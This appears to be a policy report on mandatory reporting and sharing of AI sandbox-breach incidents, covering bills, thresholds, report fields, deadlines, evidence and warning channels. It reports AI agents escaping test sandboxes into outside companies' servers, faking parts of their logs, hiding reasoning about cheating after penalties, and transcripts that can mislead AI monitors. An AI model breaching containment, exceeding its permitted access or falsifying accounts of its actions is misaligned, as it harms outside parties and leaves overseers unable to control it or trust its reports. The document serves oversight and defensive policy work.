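The exclusion affects emergency shutdowns as well as reporting, because the bill lets the government order a shutdown only when there is a covered incident. If a model escaped from a test, the company could challenge the government's authority to shut the model down.

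Moran's bill has a narrower exception for behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception applies only if the model is not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. OpenAI would struggle to use it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A developer whose unreleased model attacked a real company by mistake might have a better argument, since a hacking test is designed to elicit attacks. Drafters could close this gap by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test's intended boundary, which would still exempt deception that a tester provoked on purpose but not an attack on an outsider's server.

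### Who should report, and above what size

Developers are the natural starting point for a stronger duty, because they usually hold the model and have the money to investigate. They do not always have all the evidence, since some tests run in an evaluator's environment.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report dangers, but only the gravest ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verification organisations that check very large developers would have 72 hours to refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Commerce Department. Anthropic's draft would give registered evaluators the same time to report an "imminent enumerated risk". These duties would probably not have covered the incidents at Irregular, because the company was running tests for developers rather than auditing their safety practices, and the break-ins were far from catastrophic.

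A broader duty on evaluators would give governments a second source when a developer is slow or secretive. It could also make evaluators more independent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues, according to CalMatters. An evaluator legally bound to report can tell a client that it has no choice. The drawback is that governments would receive two accounts of the same event, though the law could reduce this duplication by letting the developer and evaluator file jointly.

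A revenue threshold would make little sense for evaluators, because AISI is a public body and a small testing company may handle the most dangerous models. An evaluator's duty could instead depend on whether the model it tests belongs to a covered developer. In the UK, the committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, which would also mean that AISI doesn't have to judge reports about its own tests.

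The proposals use very different thresholds for developers:

- **Computing power:** the FRONTIER Act's incident duty applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue and spending determine additional duties such as audits.
- **Revenue and computing cost:** the AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million.
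- **Revenue or research spending:** Anthropic's June framework, on which it based its draft, covers developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.
- **Capability:** Moran's bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide which models could pose significant risks, mainly by considering what they can do.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would probably meet all of these tests, so the choice of threshold would not have changed the 2026 count much. The choice matters more for a well-funded company that sells nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover such a company, however capable its model became, but the other proposals could.

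High thresholds also exclude models that people can download and run themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these models urgently need independent incident reporting too. They describe a June experiment at the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models could power a self-spreading program that adapts as it moves between devices. The objection is sound, but a duty on developers would only partly answer it. A developer that releases a model's weights can report what happened in its own tests, but it usually can't see what other people's copies do. Reports from users and victims would help more, and the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit them.

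### Rulemaking and periodic reports

A fixed list of reportable events will go out of date, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have narrow rulemaking powers to add new kinds of events and drop those that experts have come to understand. A kind of escape that surprises everyone this year might later only need to be counted in a yearly total. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to specify what reports contain, because existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

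The federal bills differ in how much agencies could change the rules. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department add reportable events. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security update which companies and systems it covers, but not what counts as an incident, so officials could not use that power to fix the testing exclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. That could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

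Under Moran's bill, nobody would owe a report until the Commerce Department designated the developers and models covered, which it would have 180 days to do. An administration that disliked the law could use this rulemaking to set thresholds that almost no model met. A statute could guard against this by naming a few events that are always reportable and leaving the rest to regulators.

For less urgent matters, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and combine. Evaluation organisations such as METR argue that a regular schedule saves time and reduces the temptation to rush assessments before a release. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without them, a company could avoid having to report risks by looking for them less carefully.

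They suggest that even breaches like the Hugging Face one may allow a more relaxed timeline, perhaps with a brief notice first and a fuller account later. That timeline may suit a government gathering evidence, but it could be too slow to help other developers and evaluators. AISI's incident began only four days after OpenAI's announcement. Periodic reports work better for counts of cheating and blocked attempts than for an agent that has reached someone else's server.

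### Objections to a mandatory duty

Some critics see the breaches as engineering failures that better isolation would fix. The newsletter AI Central quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the Hugging Face breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". It complains that the main proposed remedies, such as audits and federal assessments, do not address how companies build sandboxes or run hacking tests. The critics' view fits what happened at Irregular, where checking the network connection would have prevented every known incident.

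Better isolation would not have prevented the other incidents as easily. OpenAI had already repaired its sandbox once, and the agents in AISI's tests and in many of the government website cases were deliberately given internet access. Even where the cause was simple, other companies had to learn about it before they could check for it. The objection is therefore a better argument for a narrow duty to file detailed technical reports than for no duty.

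AI Central also argues that several incidents looked minor on inspection. A spam filter caught the false homicide tip, and Wikimedia found no altered public content or compromised systems. News coverage ignores how often AI agents work without trouble, and Anthropic and AISI found rates too different to settle how common trouble is. Routine reporting would give officials more than headlines to judge by. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a similar case for California's current approach, in which companies disclose evidence now so that lawmakers neither regulate too early nor wait until people are seriously harmed.

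Another argument against a stronger duty is that governments already have enough power. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central. Courts can award damages, and investigators can demand documents. Opponents can reasonably argue that these tools already work and that companies don't need another filing.

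Existing powers are better suited to punishing breaches than to revealing them, because investigators can only use these powers once they know that something has happened. The lawsuit and the probe came after public disclosures. Other developers also can't use evidence in a sealed case file. Lawsuits may even discourage voluntary disclosure, because a company that stays quiet is less likely to be sued.

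The cost of compliance is a more serious worry for smaller companies. AI Central points out that the largest companies can more easily afford legal and compliance teams, and that an open-weight project may have no central organisation to host an outside evaluator. Filling in the report is only part of the cost, since a company also has to record and search its agents' activity to know whether it has anything to report. This is a reason to view large companies' support for new rules with some suspicion. Anthropic's draft would apply only to the largest developers, but it would also replace some state laws with a federal standard that Anthropic helped write.

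Most of AI Central's examples concern audits and embedded evaluators, which cost far more than incident reports. A law can require reports without requiring either. Few small companies can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those that can should be able to keep logs of their hacking tests. Extending the duty to much smaller models, as Matias and Zhang's argument might suggest, would make this objection much stronger.

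Finally, a regulator could receive so many trivial reports that it missed the important ones. Moran's list of behaviours shows how easily this could happen, and the EU's small enforcement unit shows how little capacity a regulator may have. *Trust but Verify* treats the sorting of incident information as one of the design choices that will shape California's system for years. But the number of reports depends heavily on how the duty is drafted. A duty to report each sandbox breach would have brought in about 17 known cases in 2026, few enough for officials to read them all.

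## What a report contains and when it is due

A disclosure law has to specify which events developers must report and what they must do after one happens. The fullest procedure so far is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. A mandatory regime could adopt most of them, but it would need to add deadlines and a fixed list of what a report must contain.

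### From detection to publication

The first two practices cover preparation, which largely determines what a developer will later be able to report. Practice 1 recommends that agents reach the network only through a monitored gateway, which gives the operator a record of their outside connections. Practice 2 includes setting incident criteria and severity scores in advance, running drills and opening a channel for reports from outsiders. A company that has already written down its criteria will find it harder to decide, after an embarrassing event, that the event falls just short of them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* has a similar preparatory phase, modelled on aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biological research.

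Practices 3 and 4 deal with detection. Operators should monitor the model, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), the machine and the network, according to National Law Review. Monitoring all four is useful because a model's transcript may describe a simulated server while the network log shows a real address. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches something outside its boundary, according to The Vanguard USA. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and operators should treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it.

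Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is so much data to sift. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone, and that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If the researchers are right, developers have missed far more breaches than the 17 or so publicly known cases, and a reporting deadline would not have revealed the ones they missed.

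A developer has to preserve evidence (practice 5) and shut the agent down (practice 6) almost at once. It can't leave an agent running inside somebody else's server while engineers copy the logs, but stopping the agent can destroy evidence. Practice 1 recommends single-use infrastructure, which operators normally discard after a run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent security incidents, also warns that the text an agent was working from may exist only briefly. The safest arrangement is to write logs to a separate system throughout the run. Practice 6 also includes pausing similar agents, revoking any credentials the agent obtained and removing anything that could let it back in.

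Before restarting, the operator rebuilds from verified copies, tests its controls and checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it (practice 7). A replay tests only the route the agent took last time. In July, OpenAI closed one route and resumed its tests, and agents got out by another route the next day.

If the incident happened during training, practice 7 says the developer should also recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

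The last three practices cover reporting:

- **Affected parties (practice 8):** notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even on the way to another target, and share timelines and transcripts.
- **Government (practice 9):** first meet any legal duty to report, including to CISA and law enforcement. Then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA's. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.
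- **The public (practice 10):** share details where appropriate, "as early as feasible". National Law Review's summary adds that an independent forensic audit is advisable.

Reporting is numbered last but should start much earlier. An affected party needs a warning while the developer is still investigating, long before the developer restarts its tests.

### Three possible clocks

In an invented case, an unreleased agent under test on an evaluator's machine enters the ordering system of a dental-supplies wholesaler on 1 March and leaves on 3 March. On 20 March a routine review of network logs flags the connection. On 24 March engineers confirm that the agent got in and copied customer records.

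A 72-hour deadline would fall on 4 March if it ran from the start of the event, 23 March if it ran from detection and 27 March if it ran from confirmation.

Counting the deadline from the breach itself suits the wholesaler best, since the harm begins then. But the deadline would pass before anyone at the developer knew there was something to report. This rule could also encourage concealment, because a company that found an old breach would have to admit it had missed the deadline to report it.

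Counting the deadline from detection is more workable, but it rewards slow detection. A developer that reviews its logs quarterly can report a breach later than one that reviews them daily, and a developer that never reviews them has no duty to report. Such a deadline also does not shorten the time before detection, when most of the 2026 delays occurred.

Counting the reporting deadline from confirmation of an incident gives companies a reason to investigate slowly. A company could keep an event "under review" for weeks while it decided whether the agent had gained access. New York and Illinois limit this delay by counting from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

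Lawmakers could go further and treat a developer as knowing whatever ordinary monitoring would have revealed. But nobody has yet settled what ordinary monitoring of an AI agent involves. NIST's November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

A simpler step would be to require every report to give the dates of the event, its detection and its confirmation. The wholesaler's case would then show 19 days from the event to detection and four more to confirmation. A regulator could compare those figures across companies and ask the slowest to explain themselves. This would not catch a company that never looks for breaches, so the law would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring.

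### The fields of a report

The state laws require very little detail, as Arnold and Llerena complain. A developer could come close to complying with one sentence: "On 1 March, a model under test entered another company's ordering system."

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, proposed a fuller template for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The template's main components are deliberately general and cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Arnold and Llerena wrote in response to the Hugging Face breach, so they ask more specific questions about how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the task put the model under strong pressure and whether the developer had seen earlier warnings.

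The table combines the two approaches into fields for a sandbox breach.

| Field | What a useful entry would contain | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact model, whether it is on sale, and the version of its harness | Whether other incidents involve the same system |
| Safeguards switched off | Each protection removed or weakened for the test | Whether the released model might do the same |
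| Task and prompt | The agent's instructions, tools and incentives | Whether the task pushed the agent towards the behaviour |
| Intended boundary | What the agent was allowed to reach, and what enforced the limit | How hard it was to get out |
| Systems reached | Every outside system, with data copied, changed or deleted | Who was harmed and how badly |
| Duration | Start and end times, and whether any access continues | Where to look in other logs, and whether the danger is over |
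| Detection | Who or what noticed, when, and any earlier alerts | Whether the monitoring worked |
| Who was told | Each recipient and date | Whether affected parties had time to act |
| Cause | Established facts, kept apart from theories | What other developers should check |
| Fix | Changes made, how the developer tested them, and plans to restart | Whether the breach could happen again |
| What remains unknown | Missing evidence, open questions and the date of the next update | How far to rely on the rest |

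Two of these fields, tools and autonomy, are easy to fill in misleadingly. Pustozerova and colleagues would have developers record both the tools an agent could have used and those it did use. They draw the same distinction between planned and actual autonomy. For example, a test plan may require a person to approve each step, while the log shows that nobody did.

A report does not need to contain all the evidence behind it. Ezell and colleagues would put the exact version, basic information about the tools and redacted extracts from the logs in the report. The developer would keep the complete logs and a history of changes to the model, and would give investigators access if the incident was serious enough. This keeps the report short and protects personal data, but the developer must still have the evidence when somebody asks for it.

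### Preserving evidence

The agencies ask developers to preserve whatever an investigation needs, including model weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, and sandbox and network logs. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct each step. They should also include blocked actions, since a series of these may show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded.

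Investigators may need the model's weights and environment to run the incident again. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 after the July breaches, which helped overturn its first explanation of them. It could not have done this without the same model.

EU rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which will not apply until December 2027 or later, require operators to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the rules do not specify which details of an agent's tool use to record, and that six months may be too short for a compromise that develops gradually. Anthropic found its January breach in August, at least six months later, by which time a company that kept logs for only the minimum period might already have deleted them.

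Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would store a great deal of personal information. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that a developer extends if an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier uses. Hacking tests with reduced safeguards are an obvious candidate for a longer period, and they involve far less customer data than ordinary use, so keeping their data longer does less harm to privacy.

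### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The quickest ways to learn what an agent did, reading its written reasoning and asking it, are unreliable. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its actions. An agent may also fake parts of its logs, as OpenAI's agents did. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, argues in TechRadar that an agent's account is a claim and not evidence, and that the affected party's own logs are needed to test it.

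Under the federal practices, people should verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from outside the original model's family, because a related model might share its blind spots. A persuasive transcript can still mislead an unrelated model, as METR found when its AI tools analysed the Hugging Face breach. Records that the agent could not alter, such as those from a network gateway or the affected party's server, are better evidence than another model's assessment.

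These records still take work to interpret. Clocks on different machines may disagree, and one action can appear in a log as hundreds of small events. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a click at a certain point on a web page, which means little until someone establishes that the click was on the "approve" button.

### Finding out whose agent it was

The wholesaler in the invented case sees only an unfamiliar login from a network address that could belong to anyone. It may not realise that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone know which company was testing it. Even Hugging Face, which had far more expertise, could not identify its intruder's operator.

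The most reliable way to attribute an intrusion is to compare records from both sides. The wholesaler has the time, source address and account for each login, and the developer should have records of the matching outbound connections. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the identity an agent used for every tool call, which would help connect a stolen or newly created account with a particular run. If the agent went through a third company's systems, investigators may be unable to trace it further until that company shares its records. Notifying organisations whose systems the agent only passed through therefore helps with attribution as well as repairs.

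If the developer has noticed nothing, the wholesaler has to start the comparison, and it needs to know where to send the question. Practice 2 recommends an inbound reporting channel for this reason, but a badly designed one is of little use. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a researcher found some of CISA's internal access keys in a public repository in May. Nine of his notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem from a journalist. It later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

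In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support and to acknowledge them, ideally within two or three business days. AI developers could follow the same advice for reports of stray agents. A wholesaler that didn't know which developer to contact would still need a central office to compare its report with developers' reports.

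### The invented breach in four stages

The schedule below is an illustration, and no law sets this timetable. It counts from detection on 20 March.

| Stage | What the developer could know | What it would send | What it could not yet say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (21 March) | The model, the dates of the connection and the owner of the outside server | A warning to the wholesaler with times, network addresses and a named contact | Whether the agent got in |
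| 72 hours (23 March) | There are signs of a successful login, and the test machine was online by mistake | A preliminary notice to the government and an update to the wholesaler | What the agent copied, and whether other runs did the same |
| 15 days (4 April) | The agent copied about 2,000 customer records and created an account, which the wholesaler has closed | A factual report to the government and transcripts to the wholesaler | Why the agent continued after seeing signs that the company was real |
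| 60 days (19 May) | Results of re-running the incident, the likely cause and tests of the fix | A full report to the government and a public version | Whether a future model would behave the same way |

These dates are deadlines, and developers should report findings as soon as they confirm them. When engineers confirm on 24 March that the agent copied records, they should tell the wholesaler that day. If a search of other runs turns up a second victim, they should warn that company immediately too.

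The early deadlines are demanding but not unusual. National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response* says many contracts between businesses already require notice of a breach within 24 to 72 hours. The later stages allow for slower work, such as analysing affected data, which Mondaq's *Managing The Long Tail Of A Data Breach* says can take weeks or months in larger breaches. Even the figure of 2,000 records might therefore change after the 15-day report.

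### How reporting goes wrong

The 24-hour warning reaches the wholesaler 18 days after the agent left. Even a faster notice might not have contained the intrusion. *The Decisions That Matter Before, During, And After A Cyber-attack* (A&O Shearman, 2026) cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they compromise. Stopping an agent that quickly requires its operator to shut it down automatically. After 18 days the wholesaler can still close the extra account, change its passwords and warn its customers. After two or three months, the wait in several of the 2026 cases, it may have deleted the logs it would need to check the developer's version of events.

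A developer under pressure may also say too much too soon. On 23 March it could truthfully say it had found no evidence of copied data, but the wholesaler might take this to mean its customers were safe. The developer would have to correct that impression a day later. *Keeping Communications Credible After a Cyber Attack* (Fogg and MacMichael, 2026) advises companies to say what they know, what they do not know and how they are finding out, and to avoid early reassurance. A legal duty to correct earlier statements would also help.

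The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis. This is a good reason not to demand a root cause within 72 hours, but it hardly justifies delaying the first warning, which needs only times, addresses and a contact. National Law Review warns that an early notice with few facts can backfire if it doesn't tell the recipient when to expect more. Each notice should therefore give the date of the next one.

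Other reports are accurate but too vague to use. "A model accessed an external system because of a misconfiguration" is true of the invented breach, but the evaluator's other clients could not tell from it which machines to check, and the wholesaler's customers could not tell whether to worry. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification would record both as collisions with similar injuries. Likewise, two reports of a "sandbox breach" could refer to an open connection in one case and an agent that ignored its instructions in the other. A developer that read only the label would not know which to look for.

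## Getting warnings to other developers

In the invented case of the dental-supplies wholesaler, the evaluator's other clients may be running tests on machines with the same fault. They need to know quickly which machines to check, and for which dates. The developer could contact those companies directly, go through an industry hub, rely on a government body to relay its report, or publish a notice.

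### Four routes

Direct contact can be the quickest way to warn another developer, since an engineer can call a counterpart there within the hour and choose exactly who hears. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, told US lawmakers that companies need channels for warning one another as well as the government, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. But a company will mostly warn those it already knows, and connecting every pair of companies would take 15 separate arrangements among six companies and 190 among 20.

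A hub replaces these with one agreement and one set of rules for handling secrets. It can also remove the sender's name before passing a warning on. But it reaches only its members, and a voluntary hub receives only the warnings they choose to send.

A government body could reach every developer and evaluator in its country, and with a legal duty to report, it would not have to wait for voluntary reports. The body is likely to be slower, because officials have to check a report and decide what they may release.

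Publication reaches everyone, including criminals. It is also the only route documented to have worked in 2026, when OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its records and find three breaches. However, AISI did not halt its tests after the same announcement. A message that asks a named person to reply once the check is done is harder to ignore than a news story.

The speeds below are estimates, except for publication, where they come from the 2026 cases.

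| Route | Speed after discovery | Confidentiality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Hours | High, because the sender picks the recipients | Companies the sender knows |
| Industry hub | Hours to days | High, if members keep to the rules | Members only |
| Government relay | Days at best; yearly summaries under current state laws | Depends on the law | Potentially every developer and evaluator in the country |
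| Publication | One day to about six weeks | None | Everyone |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main hub is the Frontier Model Forum. Experts and lawyers from its member firms spent about a year working out what they could share, and all the firms then signed the March 2025 agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories:

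- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, including technical traces of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could endanger the public, such as advanced hacking.

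Sandbox breaches don't fit neatly into these categories. The first two mostly cover attacks on a model, but in a breach the model is the attacker. An agent that escapes by finding an unknown flaw does demonstrate a capability of concern. But the open connections at Irregular were faults in a test environment, and a company reading the categories literally might not think to share them. The Forum describes the list as its scope "at this stage", so members could add a category for containment failures.

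There is little public evidence of how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a functioning system for risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. No public account of the July breaches appears to mention a warning sent through it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, yet Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public announcement. Because the sharing is confidential, the Forum may have done more than outsiders can see.

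If OpenAI had warned the Forum's members through the hub on 6 July, when it reported the first flaw to JFrog, other companies could have started checking their own package software and logs 15 days before its public announcement. But OpenAI's responders did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

Another limit is that the Forum's pilot covered only six companies. It did not include xAI or Nvidia, which signed the White House accord in September, or the evaluators AISI and Irregular. A hub for sandbox breaches would need to include evaluators, because they run many of the tests and can see when several clients share a problem.

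### What governments have built

The US government already accepts voluntary reports. In January 2025, CISA published a 33-page playbook for sharing information about threats to AI systems. About 150 specialists from government and industry helped prepare it. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes the playbook's checklist, which covers the incident or vulnerability, how the sender detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. The sender emails the answers to CISA's partnership with industry, and the playbook lists what the agency might do with them.

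The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre. Companies in many industries, including banking and electricity, use such centres to exchange warnings about attacks. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI centre and share information about AI security threats across critical industries. No such centre appears to be operating as of early December 2026. The planned centre was also meant to serve more than AI developers, so it would have needed a separate group for them.

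Gold Eagle, a federal clearing house for software flaws that AI models discover, comes closest to a working relay. The White House announced it on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. An official said it would keep participants from duplicating work, confirm that reported flaws were real, and bring government and industry engineers together to fix the most urgent ones (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Participation is voluntary. Participants include developers of open-source AI models (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*), so Gold Eagle may reach some companies outside the Forum.

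The Treasury, CISA and the defence department run Gold Eagle, which reports flaws to software makers through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. Gold Eagle could have handled the flaws in JFrog's software, but it has no obvious place for a report that an agent ignored its instructions, because no software maker can issue a patch for that.

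NIST's planned community on incident management would be a better place to share such lessons. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to use Task Group 8 of its AI consortium to bring together organisations that build and test highly capable agents, focusing on monitoring and containment. Members of the group had already commented on the October federal guidance, according to The Vanguard USA. But NIST has set no deadlines for this work, and a discussion group that meets occasionally can't replace urgent alerts.

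Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted common report formats and stronger contract terms on incident notices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Contracts could help without any new law. A developer could require its evaluator to tell every client about any misconfigured test machine within a day of finding it. The contract would also have to let the evaluator describe the fault without breaching confidentiality to the client whose test exposed it.

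### A clearing house proposed in 2024

Two years before the breaches, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early-warning system for AI, loosely modelled on coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Its "dual-use capabilities" are abilities that pose serious risks but may also help defenders, such as finding software flaws automatically.

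Their system has three roles. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, discover that a model has a worrying ability and report it, voluntarily or under a legal duty. A coordinator inside the US government receives the reports and picks out the important ones. Defenders, including government agencies, AI companies and the firms that supply computing power, act on those reports. The coordinator tries to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the ability.

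In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers before release that its model is very good at hacking. The developer tells the coordinator, and the government and AI companies use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues saw reporting to the coordinator as a minimum and expected companies to keep their other contacts. They also warned that if definitions were vague, companies afraid of liability might flood the coordinator with reports, while others might hold back because they doubted that the law would protect them.

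The US has not adopted the whole design. The design would have strengthened reporting duties under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. Gold Eagle has a similar structure, with a federal office that checks reports and passes them to those who can act, but it handles software flaws rather than the abilities or conduct of AI models.

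The design would need some changes to handle sandbox breaches. A company may keep a dangerous ability secret for months while defenders prepare. But after a breach, somebody outside has already suffered an intrusion, and other developers may be running the same tests that day, so the coordinator would have to send a short alert before it finished assessing the report's importance.

### Patterns across several developers

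A body that receives everyone's reports can also notice things that no single company can. Gomez, Harré and colleagues examined this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (April 2026). They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten cases to see what they would have flagged, and on what evidence.

Under one criterion, assessors judge incidents together if they share a root cause and occur within a set period. For example, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised deepfakes, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image alone fell below the threshold for a serious incident, but the group exceeded it. Gomez and colleagues concluded that triggers based on patterns need data from several developers, which companies could share in anonymised form.

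Their evidence for that conclusion is modest. The method depends on assessors' judgement, none of the ten cases was a sandbox breach, and the deepfakes came from a single company's product. They also acknowledge that matching incidents across companies is difficult. Anthropic's and Meta's breaches, which involved the same evaluator, are a stronger example than any of theirs, because each company's records showed only its own misconfigured tests.

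More data from developers would not reveal every pattern. Gomez and colleagues point to a Russian influence campaign that even complete records from every AI company would not have exposed. Intelligence work, journalism and media audits uncovered it. A relay for sandbox breaches would also need reports from affected parties, who may see an intruder that no developer has noticed.

### The scientists' letter and an international body

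In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. Reuters reports that the body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. The scientists also want developers to air-gap frontier models at first, cutting them off from all outside networks, and to keep them under independent oversight. They argued that voluntary commitments are not enough, and asked companies to adopt strict containment immediately while governments work on the other measures.

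Reuters describes the registry as covering "significant" security incidents, whereas BetaKit says companies would report every security incident involving a containment failure. BetaKit's version would capture small failures that may share a cause with large ones. In both versions, the records would eventually become public, because the scientists believe learning and accountability require it.

A record that opens only "eventually" may stay closed for six months, and during that time a company with the same fault can't learn from it. The body would therefore need to send confidential alerts as well as keep a registry.

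The scientists called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign, has similarly argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories draw a different conclusion from his, however, because they think companies will keep making such mistakes unless someone outside the companies sets standards and records the failures.

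Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a similar idea. His international "technology stability board" would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models, and would include a way to report incidents, according to BetaKit. The board would have far more power than a registry needs, and governments may be slower to agree to it. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act is already sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

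An international body would also depend on governments letting their companies talk to it. Until October, the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AISI early access to models for safety tests. A channel that includes less friendly countries will be harder to keep open.

### Antitrust law and the expiring sharing law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so company lawyers tend to be nervous about any regular exchange of information between rivals. But a warning about an open network connection carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

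The danger grows if companies exchange release dates or the abilities of unreleased models, or agree that all of them will pause testing until they have fixed a fault. It would be safer to share only the facts and let each recipient decide for itself whether to pause. A legal duty to warn would also help, since a company that obeys a statute is not making a private deal with its rivals, but the statute should still limit what the warning contains.

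The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from certain lawsuits, and from antitrust claims, when they exchange indicators of cyber threats or ways to defend against them. It does not protect exchanges about future competitive plans. A description of the flaw in JFrog's software would fit the law well. But an account of how a company's training made its model reckless might not count as a threat indicator, and it could reveal a lot about the company's next product.

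The law runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that Congress has already let it lapse twice. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, says any long renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

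Senators were still negotiating the defence bill on 3 December, eight days before the deadline. Senate leader John Thune hoped to pass it in a larger package with government funding (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). If the sharing law lapses again, developers could still warn one another, but their lawyers would have to assess each message without the law's protections. The 35 business associations lobbying for renewal say the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty those protections provide.

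### Trade secrets, attackers and rival countries

Firms that share cyber warnings generally leave out intellectual property, personal data, financial losses and anything that could identify them if the warning leaked, according to INSA, a US association of intelligence and security organisations. This works well for a misconfigured machine, because another company can check for the same fault without knowing whose test went wrong, but less well when the cause lies in how a company trained its model, because the useful part of the warning may be intellectual property the company would leave out.

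AI developers are also harder to keep anonymous than banks or hospitals, because only a few companies train the most capable models and they know a lot about one another's products. A warning that mentions an unreleased model, a particular benchmark and a date may identify the sender to any well-informed reader. A hub could reduce this risk by leaving out details that recipients don't need for their checks.

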